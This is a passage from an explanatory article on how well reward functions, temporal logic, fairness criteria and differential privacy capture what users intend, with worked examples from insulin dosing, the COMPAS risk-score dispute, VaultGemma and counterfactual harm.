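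To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random lists of acceptable policies, 200 lists at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some lists that no reward function could express, and the share of such lists rose as the policies on a list became less alike. People don't choose tasks at random, though, so we can't infer from these shares how often a doctor would encounter the problem.

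### Finding a reward function or showing there is none

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each state's weight is how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. Given a list of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates these weights for every policy on the list and every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It then writes an equation wherever two policies must have equal value and an inequality wherever one must have a higher value than the other. Linear programming, a standard method for such systems, finds the rewards that satisfy them all by the widest margin or shows that no rewards do.

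In one test, the learner had to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a fire, with a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. Only two very cautious policies were acceptable. Both never step towards the fire, even on the shortest route to the goal, and instead wait for a slip to carry the learner past. With the constructed rewards, the learner quickly found one of these policies. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the learner settled on slightly different policies.

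The algorithm is of limited use for real problems because it needs the probability of every transition in the environment and a complete list of acceptable policies. A doctor who had both would have little need for a pump that learns. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so a reward function may not carry over from one environment to another.

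If the user has a single policy in mind, it is easy to express as a reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every policy with one fixed action per state is optimal under some Markov reward. For example, the engineer can give 1 point whenever the system takes the desired action and 0 otherwise. But the engineer must then already know the right action in every state, which training was supposed to discover.

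### Several goals, risk, and what could happen

Skalse and Abate therefore set a stricter standard, under which a reward function expresses a task only if it ranks all policies as the user would. Training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward function must also rank mediocre policies correctly. They show that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks of three familiar kinds by this standard.

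When a task has several goals, each with its own reward function, a single reward can express their combination only if it is a weighted sum. This rules out "maximise glucose control, provided that hypoglycemia stays below a limit", except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit. It also rules out "minimise hypoglycemia first, and use control only to break ties". A penalty with weight λ is a weighted sum, so no choice of λ can reproduce the full ranking that a constraint implies.

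Caution about risk is also hard to express. Suppose one policy always earns 5 points and another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would choose the first. Economists model this preference by applying a curve that flattens as the total grows. With a square root, the safe policy scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots, so each step's contribution depends on how much the system has already earned. Skalse and Abate proved that when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to another reward's totals for all conceivable trajectories; it can only rescale and shift them. A suitable reward may exist in an environment where few trajectories are possible, but the engineer would need to know that environment in detail to find it.

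They call the third kind modal tasks, because these concern what the system could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which a robot can obey without ever going back. Similarly, a doctor might want an insulin pump never to put the patient at risk of dangerously low blood sugar from skipping one meal, even if the patient never skips one. If the engineer knows how a particular environment works, an ordinary reward can express such a task there, for instance by penalising every state with no way back. No single reward can express it in all environments, unless the modal part makes no difference. This gap is serious because requests to avoid side effects or irreversible damage are often modal.

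### The conditions under which reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, defend reward by working out exactly what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a preference between outcomes, where an outcome may be a lottery over possible histories. Four of their five conditions are the classic axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

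- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: if someone prefers A to B, mixing both with the same chance of C doesn't change that.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues call the fifth condition temporal γ-indifference. Under this condition, putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the preference between them by a factor that depends on the step, but cannot reverse it. They proved that a Markov reward with step-dependent discounting can express a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions.

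"Give the same dose at both meals" breaks the fifth condition because the dinner dose the doctor prefers depends on whether the breakfast dose was normal or high. According to Bowling and colleagues, one of the 2021 counterexamples, a task in which the learner must choose different actions in the two states, breaks the same condition. Another counterexample concerns two policies that differ only in a state the learner never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reasonably don't count that as a real difference between goals, since the two policies always lead to the same outcomes.

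Preferences that include a constraint can violate independence or continuity. Suppose a doctor requires that at most 5% of days include hypoglycemia. Policy A has 4% such days and fair glucose control, and policy B has 6% and excellent control, so the doctor must prefer A. Now suppose a coin flip assigns each patient either to A or to policy C, which never causes hypoglycemia but controls glucose poorly. This mixture averages 2% bad days, and the same mixture of B and C averages 3%. Both meet the limit, so the doctor should now prefer the mixture with B, which violates independence. The doctor could instead reject any chance of B, however small and however much control improves, because a patient assigned to B would still have too many bad days. That preference violates continuity.

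Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their account of a goal. One can take this as a criticism of constraints or of the axioms. A doctor who would accept no extra hypoglycemia for any gain in blood-sugar control violates the continuity axiom, which requires some rate at which the two can be traded. The completeness axiom is demanding too. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, the reward hypothesis restricts us to goals whose values are all comparable on one scale. This is a further reason to keep strict limits outside the reward, as the Seldonian algorithms do.

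*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) uses terms from linguistics to relate rewards to goals. Reward is syntax, and its meaning is a preference over behaviour. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with very different numbers mean the same thing if they rank behaviour in the same way.

### Adding memory

Several of these failures disappear once the reward can depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues note that any goal that meets the four classic axioms has a reward of this kind, in which the reward for each step is the change in the value of the whole history so far. But the system might then have to remember everything that has happened, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

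A reward machine is a compromise that adds a small, fixed set of memory states to the reward function. Each step updates the memory, and the reward depends on both the memory and the step. For "the same dose at both meals", the machine stores the breakfast dose and gives a point at dinner if the dinner dose matches it. It can also express the doctor's first request exactly, by subtracting a point only when a high dinner dose follows a high breakfast dose. The learning algorithm treats the memory as part of the state and otherwise works as usual, but it has more states to learn about.

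*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) gives an example of a task that needs a reward with memory. A car must visit a petrol station exactly once. It can stay at home or drive to the station and back, and its score is its average reward per step over an unlimited time. A successful car stays at home forever after its one visit, so its long-run average is the reward for staying at home, the same as for a car that never leaves. No memoryless reward can separate the two. A reward machine can, because it tracks whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one, and gives 1 point per step only while the count is one.

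Engineers also use reward machines for tasks whose steps have a fixed order. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent in a simulated office earns 1, 2 and 10 points for three errands, but only if it completes them in the right order.

An ordinary reward machine has a fixed number of memory states, so it can't enforce a rule that requires an unlimited count, such as "never deliver more parcels than customers have ordered" when the totals have no upper bound. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) proposes an extension that handles counting and conditions with parameters. Rewards learned from people have a similar weakness. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which ranks 17 ways of specifying objectives by what they can express, notes that many reward-learning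 methods assume a Markov objective. Such a method will fit the wrong kind of function if people's judgments depend on the order of events.

### Linear temporal logic

The user can write a logical formula about how events unfold over time instead of choosing numbers. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to verify that systems behave correctly, has four main operators: G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). In formulas, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

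| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G ¬low | Blood glucose is never low |
| F target | Blood glucose reaches the target range at some point |
| G (low → X alarm) | An alarm follows every low reading at the next step |
| (¬petrol) U (petrol ∧ X G ¬petrol) | The car visits the petrol station exactly once |

A run of the system, which may go on forever, either satisfies a logical formula or violates it, and the learner's objective is to maximise the probability of satisfying it. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that stating the desired behaviour as a whole is more natural than assigning rewards to single steps. People can also test the trained policy against the formula.

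LTL can't express "always be able to return to the start", because it describes what happens and not what could happen. Some other temporal logics can. LTL also depends on a labelling function, a rule that determines from the state whether a term such as "low" is true. The formula G ¬deceived is as short as G ¬low, but it is useless until somebody supplies a rule for determining from the recorded state whether a person has been deceived.

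### Why "never" is harder to learn than "not in the first 100 steps"

A logical formula can express "never", but an algorithm may not be able to learn to comply with it. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied when an algorithm can offer a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. An algorithm with this guarantee returns, after a known number of interactions and with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of interactions may depend on the formula, ε, δ, and how many states and actions there are, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

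Yang and colleagues proved that such a guarantee exists for a formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Not in the first 100 steps" meets this condition. "Never" and "eventually" do not, because a run that has gone well for a million steps may still go wrong, and a run that has not yet succeeded may still succeed later.

Their explanation uses two environments that look alike. In each, the learner starts in a waiting state with two buttons. Each press of one button leads to a good state with probability p, and each press of the other leads to a bad state with the same probability. Otherwise the learner stays where it is. The environments differ only in which button is which, and the task is never to reach the bad state. The learner always succeeds if it keeps pressing the button that can lead to the good state, and eventually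 fails if it keeps pressing the other.

Until a press leads somewhere, the learner can only guess. The probability that N presses all lead nowhere is (1 − p)ᴺ, and from this Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of presses:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least about 2,300 presses if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small and the learner doesn't know it, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. When Yang and colleagues lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in experiments with existing algorithms, the number of samples needed for reliable learning rose steeply, as the formula predicts. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm offers a PAC guarantee for "always safe" or "eventually reach".

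A limit of 100 steps removes the difficulty. If p is very small, even the wrong button will probably do no harm within 100 presses, so choosing it hardly matters. If p is large enough to matter, the learner will probably observe the harm. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 23,000 presses are enough in this example, whatever p is.

No pump runs forever, so a doctor could replace "never" with "not in the next ten years". The two-button example, though, needs about 230 presses for every step in the period. At one step per minute, a ten-year guarantee would take about 2,300 years of practice, which might be possible in a simulator but not with a patient. The insulin experiments avoided this difficulty because their constraint applied to the average over single days, and each recorded day was a complete example.

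### Ways round the result

The theorem assumes that the learner has no information about the transition probabilities, so one way to avoid its conclusion is to provide some. An algorithm can have a guarantee if it is given the smallest probability of any possible transition. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a different quantity, the recurrence time. This is roughly how long a run takes to settle into its permanent pattern and go through it twice. Given that number, their algorithm needs only a polynomial number of samples.

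The user still has to supply the recurrence time, or a bound on it. If only the smallest transition probability is known, Perez and colleagues give a formula for a bound, but the result can be very large. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 600 billion steps. The true recurrence time may be far shorter, but an algorithm with no better information has to use the bound.

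Discounting makes learning guarantees possible because distant events hardly count, but for the same reason it distorts the meaning of "never" and "eventually". With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation 500 steps from now weighs less than 1% as much as one now. If reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, a policy that is certain to reach it, but only at step 500, scores 0.007. A policy that has a 50% chance of reaching it at step 10, and otherwise fails, scores 0.45. An engineer who knew the delays could choose a γ closer to 1. But Alur and colleagues proved that when the transition probabilities are unknown, no discounted reward chosen in advance is sure to preserve the best policies for "eventually reach" or "always safe", even if the reward can depend on the entire history.

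Average rewards preserve the meaning better because later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Alur and colleagues showed that a reward machine with average rewards can express both of these objectives, and asked whether this holds for every LTL formula. Le and colleagues proved that it does. Under their translation, any policy with the highest average reward also has the highest chance of satisfying the formula. They also give an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. It reaches the best policy only in the limit, and it is still impossible to give a guarantee after finitely many steps.

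Research since then has improved particular cases. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal bounds on the number of samples needed for one family of long-run objectives. The bounds apply to a learner that can sample transitions from any state it chooses. The paper leaves multiple constraints and the broader class of formulas that includes LTL to future work.

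*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) deals with "eventually reach", the core step in solving LTL objectives generally. Its algorithm guesses the smallest transition probability and halves the guess at each stage, so the guess eventually becomes low enough for a PAC guarantee to apply. It also halves the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure at each stage. Eventually the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within that error must be optimal. Because the chances of failure add up to a finite total, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage the algorithm returns only optimal policies. When that stage comes depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so a user can't tell from the algorithm's output whether it has passed. In tests on standard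 benchmarks, though, the algorithm found optimal policies quickly.

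## Fairness and privacy, where exact definitions exist

An algorithm may easily learn to satisfy a formula that misses what the user meant. Fairness and privacy are better tests of how closely a careful definition can match the user's meaning than the low-glucose formula in the insulin experiments, which was only an illustration. Researchers have worked on exact definitions of fairness and privacy for years, and engineers know how to train systems that meet them.

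### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a tool that many US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It turns official records and the defendant's answers to a questionnaire into a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters at the news organisation tested COMPAS for racial bias. They obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who was arrested again within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

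The table applies three definitions of fairness to counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Each definition requires one or two rates to be equal for both groups.

| Definition | Rate that must be equal | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all defendants with a higher-risk score | 59% | 35% |
| Equalized odds | False positive rate (FPR): share with a higher-risk score among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
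| Equalized odds | False negative rate (FNR): share with a low score among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV): share with a new arrest among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the tool had predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk score was right about equally often for both groups. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the company had designed the tool to achieve this and argued that a test with equal accuracy for all groups cannot be biased. Both sides calculated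 correctly from the same data but disagreed about which rows of the table should be equal for both groups.

Neither side relied on demographic parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds it hard to justify for predicting crime, though it can suit hiring or university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. They add that if the groups repay their loans at different rates, even a perfect predictor would violate it. They propose equalized odds instead, which a perfect predictor always satisfies.

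### Why the rows can't all match

Chouldechova showed that predictive parity and equalized odds conflict whenever the groups' base rates differ. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members who reoffend, which in these data means being arrested again.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them as high risk. That makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

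FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If both groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ, unless the tool makes no false flags or no correct ones.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. For 70% of its flags to be right, it must flag 500 people in total, so it wrongly flags 150 of the 500 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.30. In the second group, the base rate is 0.3, so the tool flags 210 of the 300 who reoffend and 300 people in total. It wrongly flags 90 of the 700 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.13. People who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although PPV and FNR are the same in both.

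In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Using COMPAS's PPV and FNR for white defendants for both groups, the formula gives a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would therefore produce most of the gap that ProPublica found.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

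- Calibration: in each group, 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who reoffend, and y the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, and therefore y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). If x is 0.6 in both groups, y must be 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and about 0.17 in a group with a base rate of 0.3. When x is the same in both groups, y can also be the same only if the base rates are equal, or if x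 is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.

The theorem holds for any way of assigning scores, so it would still apply if a judge's own estimates replaced the tool. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) likewise concludes that, except in trivial cases, no method can satisfy every kind of fairness at once.

### Criteria that can still be met

These results rule out exact equality, but a user can accept a tolerance, as in the Seldonian constraints. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which smaller tolerances can be met only as cases get closer to perfect prediction or equal base rates. Moderate tolerances still leave some room for imperfect prediction and unequal base rates, and Chouldechova calculated how much there was in Broward County.

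If PPV must be exactly equal for both groups, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. But if PPV may differ by even five percentage points, a wide range of error rates becomes possible. By Chouldechova's formula, matching both error rates exactly would require a PPV of about 0.70 for Black defendants, compared with 0.59 for white defendants. Chouldechova tried something close to this by reinterpreting the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups. ProPublica reported that the resulting predictions were right 59% of the time for white defendants and 69% of the time for Black defendants.

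One way to do this is to use different cut-offs, so that a score of 5 might count as high risk for a white defendant but not for a Black one. "You would have to treat people differently," Chouldechova told ProPublica. Hardt and colleagues give a general method that adjusts a finished predictor without retraining it. It sets a separate cut-off for each group, and where that isn't enough to equalise both error rates, it decides some borderline cases at random. Some people who want equal error rates may well object to deciding cases at random to achieve them.

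The appropriate criterion also depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone above the cut-off and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who don't reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties were twelve months in jail and none, the Broward County rates would give Black defendants who don't reoffend an average of 5.4 months, and white defendants who don't reoffend 2.8. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support. A false positive then means that someone gets help they didn't need, and the greater concern may be false negatives, which leave people with too little help.

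People can still turn a particular fairness complaint into a constraint despite the theorems, as Thomas and colleagues did with five definitions, one at a time, in the grade-prediction experiments. But the theorems rule out a single tool that satisfies everybody. If Northpointe entered an equation about PPV and ProPublica entered one about error rates, each would get a tool that the other considered biased.

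The defendants had no say in the choice of definition. Officials in Broward County told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores. The Washington Post (2016) reported that the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

### Whether the formula measures what it is supposed to

A user who has chosen equalized odds still has to ask what the numbers in it measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, address this with construct validity, another tool from measurement theory. A construct is something that can't be observed directly, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, so a system has to use a proxy. Construct validity is the degree to which the measurements capture the construct, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

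| Aspect | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything relevant to the construct, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do the measurements agree with well-tested measures of the same construct? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they follow some other construct more closely than they should? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that the measure leaves out? |
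| Hypothesis validity | Do they support what researchers expect to be true of the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use them? |

COMPAS has a problem with content validity because it defines reoffending as a new arrest. That definition includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that don't lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch half the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The measured base rates will then be 20% and 10%. A tool could satisfy equalized odds exactly for arrests and still be far from satisfying it for crimes. Comparing COMPAS with another tool that uses arrests might not reveal the problem, since the two will tend to agree.

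Jacobs and Wallach's other main example is software that US healthcare providers use to select patients for extra care. This care is meant for patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict future costs instead. A patient who has trouble getting to a doctor costs less than an equally sick patient who doesn't. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach describe, found that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black, although one would expect a high share given the racial differences in health in the United States. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs also differed in how sick they were, so the model failed on predictive validity too, and predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this.

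Fairness is itself a construct, and Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested", meaning that people have conflicting ideas of it. On their reading, Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about values, specifically whether a score should have the same meaning for everyone (predictive parity) or mistakes should fall equally on both groups (equalized odds). Jacobs and Wallach advise stating which idea of fairness a formula is meant to capture. That seems right, but it won't settle the disagreement. There is also no threshold at which a formula counts as valid, because construct validity is a matter of degree.

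The definitions in the COMPAS table can't express some complaints about fairness, because they use only a person's group, the outcome and the prediction. Hardt and colleagues describe two hypothetical credit scores. One combines an applicant's financial record with the applicant's group, or with a close stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. The other is income, which helps to determine who repays and happens to differ between the groups. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both cases, which means every test that uses only these three quantities gives the same result for both scores. Many people would call the first score profiling, but not the second. To write "don't profile" as a formula, the user would need to add assumptions about what causes what.

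Researchers have since applied construct validity to AI systems more widely. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's scheme to examine language models that grade other models' answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies construct validity to tests of AI agents and notes that the idea has received little attention in practice.

### Differential privacy

One definition of privacy for training data has become standard. It addresses the complaint that language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites an attack that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, an early language model.

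Deleting private information before training is probably only a partial remedy. Software can remove a phone number in the usual format fairly well, but it is much less reliable when someone spells out the digits in words, and it is hard to see how it could find every sentence that hints at a person's divorce.

Differential privacy gets round the problem of recognising private information by limiting the influence of every record, whatever the record contains. A training algorithm A is ε-differentially private if

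Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible trained models. The probabilities come from randomness in the training. If ε is 0, no record has any effect and the model can't learn anything. If ε is 2, adding one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e², or about 7.4. Let S be all the models that complete "Alice's phone number is" correctly. If training without Alice's record produces such a model one time in a million, training with it does so at most 7.4 times in a million. In practice, engineers use a slightly weaker version that adds a tiny number δ to the right-hand side, as an allowance for rare failures.

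Like the Seldonian requirement, this is a condition on the algorithm. But it has no measure g(θ) to estimate, and testing the finished model can't establish that it holds, so the engineer proves it from the design of the training procedure. The guarantee holds for any dataset, whereas fairness constraints need enough data about each group.

### Private training step by step

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes each example's gradient, the change to the model's adjustable numbers that would most quickly improve its prediction on that example. It then averages these gradients and moves the model a little in that direction. A very unusual example can have a large gradient, which is one way a model can memorise it. The private version changes the procedure as follows.

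1. **Clip.** The algorithm shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No example can then move the model by more than a known amount.
2. **Add noise.** The algorithm adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise from a bell curve to every number in the total, and uses the result to update the model. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any particular example was in the batch.
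3. **Count the privacy loss.** Each update reveals a little about the data, and the losses accumulate. A program called an accountant calculates a bound on the total from the amount of noise, the number of updates and the chance that an example is in a batch. The engineer chooses the settings so that the total stays within the intended ε and δ.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with about a billion adjustable numbers that Google trained from scratch with this method. Training took 100,000 updates, each on a random batch of about 518,000 text sequences. The noise on each adjustable number had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit. Across a billion numbers, the total noise is roughly 19,000 times the largest contribution from a single sequence. Private training needs such large batches because a pattern shared by every sequence in a batch can contribute up to 518,000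 times as much as one sequence, which is enough to exceed the noise.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). To check for memorisation, the VaultGemma team took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens in the sample. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some.

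The model is also much less capable than an ordinary one of its size.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (simple science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team says the model performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of Gemma 2, an older generation than the Gemma 3 model in the comparison. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the same two models on FactScore, which measures the percentage of factual statements in a text that are correct. VaultGemma averaged 43.2% on AI topics and 39.5% on science, while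 Gemma 3 averaged 51.9% and 50.4%.

A loss of factual knowledge is to be expected, because the definition does not distinguish private facts from public ones. It gives a date that appears in only one encyclopedia article the same protection as somebody's phone number. A user worried about phone numbers would not consider the date private, so the formula covers more than the user intended.

### Records and secrets

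The guarantee also covers too little, according to Brown and colleagues. It protects records, and somebody has to decide what counts as a record. Engineers have defined it as a single word, a sentence, a document or everything a person has written. In VaultGemma, a record can contain several short documents or only part of a long one.

If the same information appears in k records, the guarantee weakens from ε to kε. The VaultGemma team sampled some documents up to seven times and says that it counts repeated sequences as separate units. For text that appears in seven sequences, ε rises from 2 to 14, and the limit on how much the text can multiply the probability of any training outcome rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million, which gives little protection on its own. Actual leakage is often much smaller than the proven limit, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, but people choose differential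 privacy because it offers a proof.

A larger unit gives only partial protection. In Brown and colleagues' main example, Alice texts her friend Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later tells Charlie the news. If the unit is everything one person has written, the guarantee limits the effect of Alice's own messages, but Bob's messages also contain her secret. If the unit is every conversation Alice took part in, it still excludes Bob's conversation with Charlie. The model could therefore learn about the divorce even if Alice had asked the company not to use any of her data.

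Information does not become less private just because many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for a year before publication. Differential privacy gives negligible protection to something that 300 people write about, even though a leak from their emails could have exposed a source.

Brown and colleagues argue that people expect contextual integrity, a concept from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it was shared. A counsellor may tell emergency services about a client's crisis if the client is in danger, but may not tell a neighbour. The counsellor remembers the conversation in either case. People protect privacy mostly by judging when to speak, whereas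 private training prevents the model from remembering. Private training also applies only to the training data. If Alice later pastes her messages into a chatbot that can send emails, her privacy depends on what the chatbot does with them, which ε does not limit.

Defining the record as a secret would extend the guarantee to every mention of Alice's divorce, but somebody would have to find all those mentions, including Bob's question about custody. Differential privacy was attractive because it made that kind of search unnecessary. Brown and colleagues recommend training only on text that its writers intended for the public, though they admit that such text is hard to separate from text that is merely accessible. In 2022 they thought the methods of the time could not judge context. Language models have since become much better at this, but there is no proof that a model will judge correctly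 what to disclose.

The guarantee is still useful. Brown and colleagues agree that it suits data in which each person contributes one record about themselves, such as a diagnosis, and that private training is better for any individual than the same training without the guarantee. Equalized odds is similarly useful to someone whose complaint is about who is harmed by false alarms. Both formulas are exact, and engineers can build systems that satisfy them, but each captures only part of what people mean by "unfair" or "a breach of privacy".

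Describing a narrow result with a broad word can mislead people. Jacobs and Wallach warn that people may adopt a system labelled "fair" without examining it further, and Brown and colleagues say that users have sometimes taken differential privacy as a promise that their secrets are safe. "False positive rates for new arrests differ by at most five points" and "ε ≤ 2 for each 1,024-token sequence" are less appealing descriptions, but a defendant or Alice could at least ask what they leave out.

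## Harm, deception and manipulation, where the definition needs more than the outcome

Harm, deception and manipulation, like profiling, depend on what causes what. A patient's death doesn't show whether the treatment killed them, and a false statement doesn't show whether the speaker lied or made a mistake.

An engineer who wants a formula for one of these behaviours can face any of three problems. There may be no agreed definition. There may be an exact definition but no way to measure the quantity it describes. Or measuring that quantity may require a causal model, which describes how each variable affects the others.

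### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so an objective based only on survival would score them equally. But only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without it. According to the paper, doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

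Their definition of harm compares what happened with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the system had acted differently. The engineer chooses a default action, here no treatment, and a utility function U, which gives a number to how well off the patient is. The expected harm of an action a is

E[max(0, U(default) − U(a))]

where both utilities belong to the same patient. An action harms a patient only if the default would have left them better off, and the harm is the size of the difference. Swapping the two utilities gives the expected benefit. Benefit minus harm is the overall gain in expected utility.

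In the table, survival is 1 and death is 0. Treatment 2 is assumed to be equally likely to kill patients who would have lived and patients who would have died.

| Treatment | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

To make a system avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected utility. With λ = 1, treatment 1 keeps its score of 0.8 and treatment 2 falls to 0.7.

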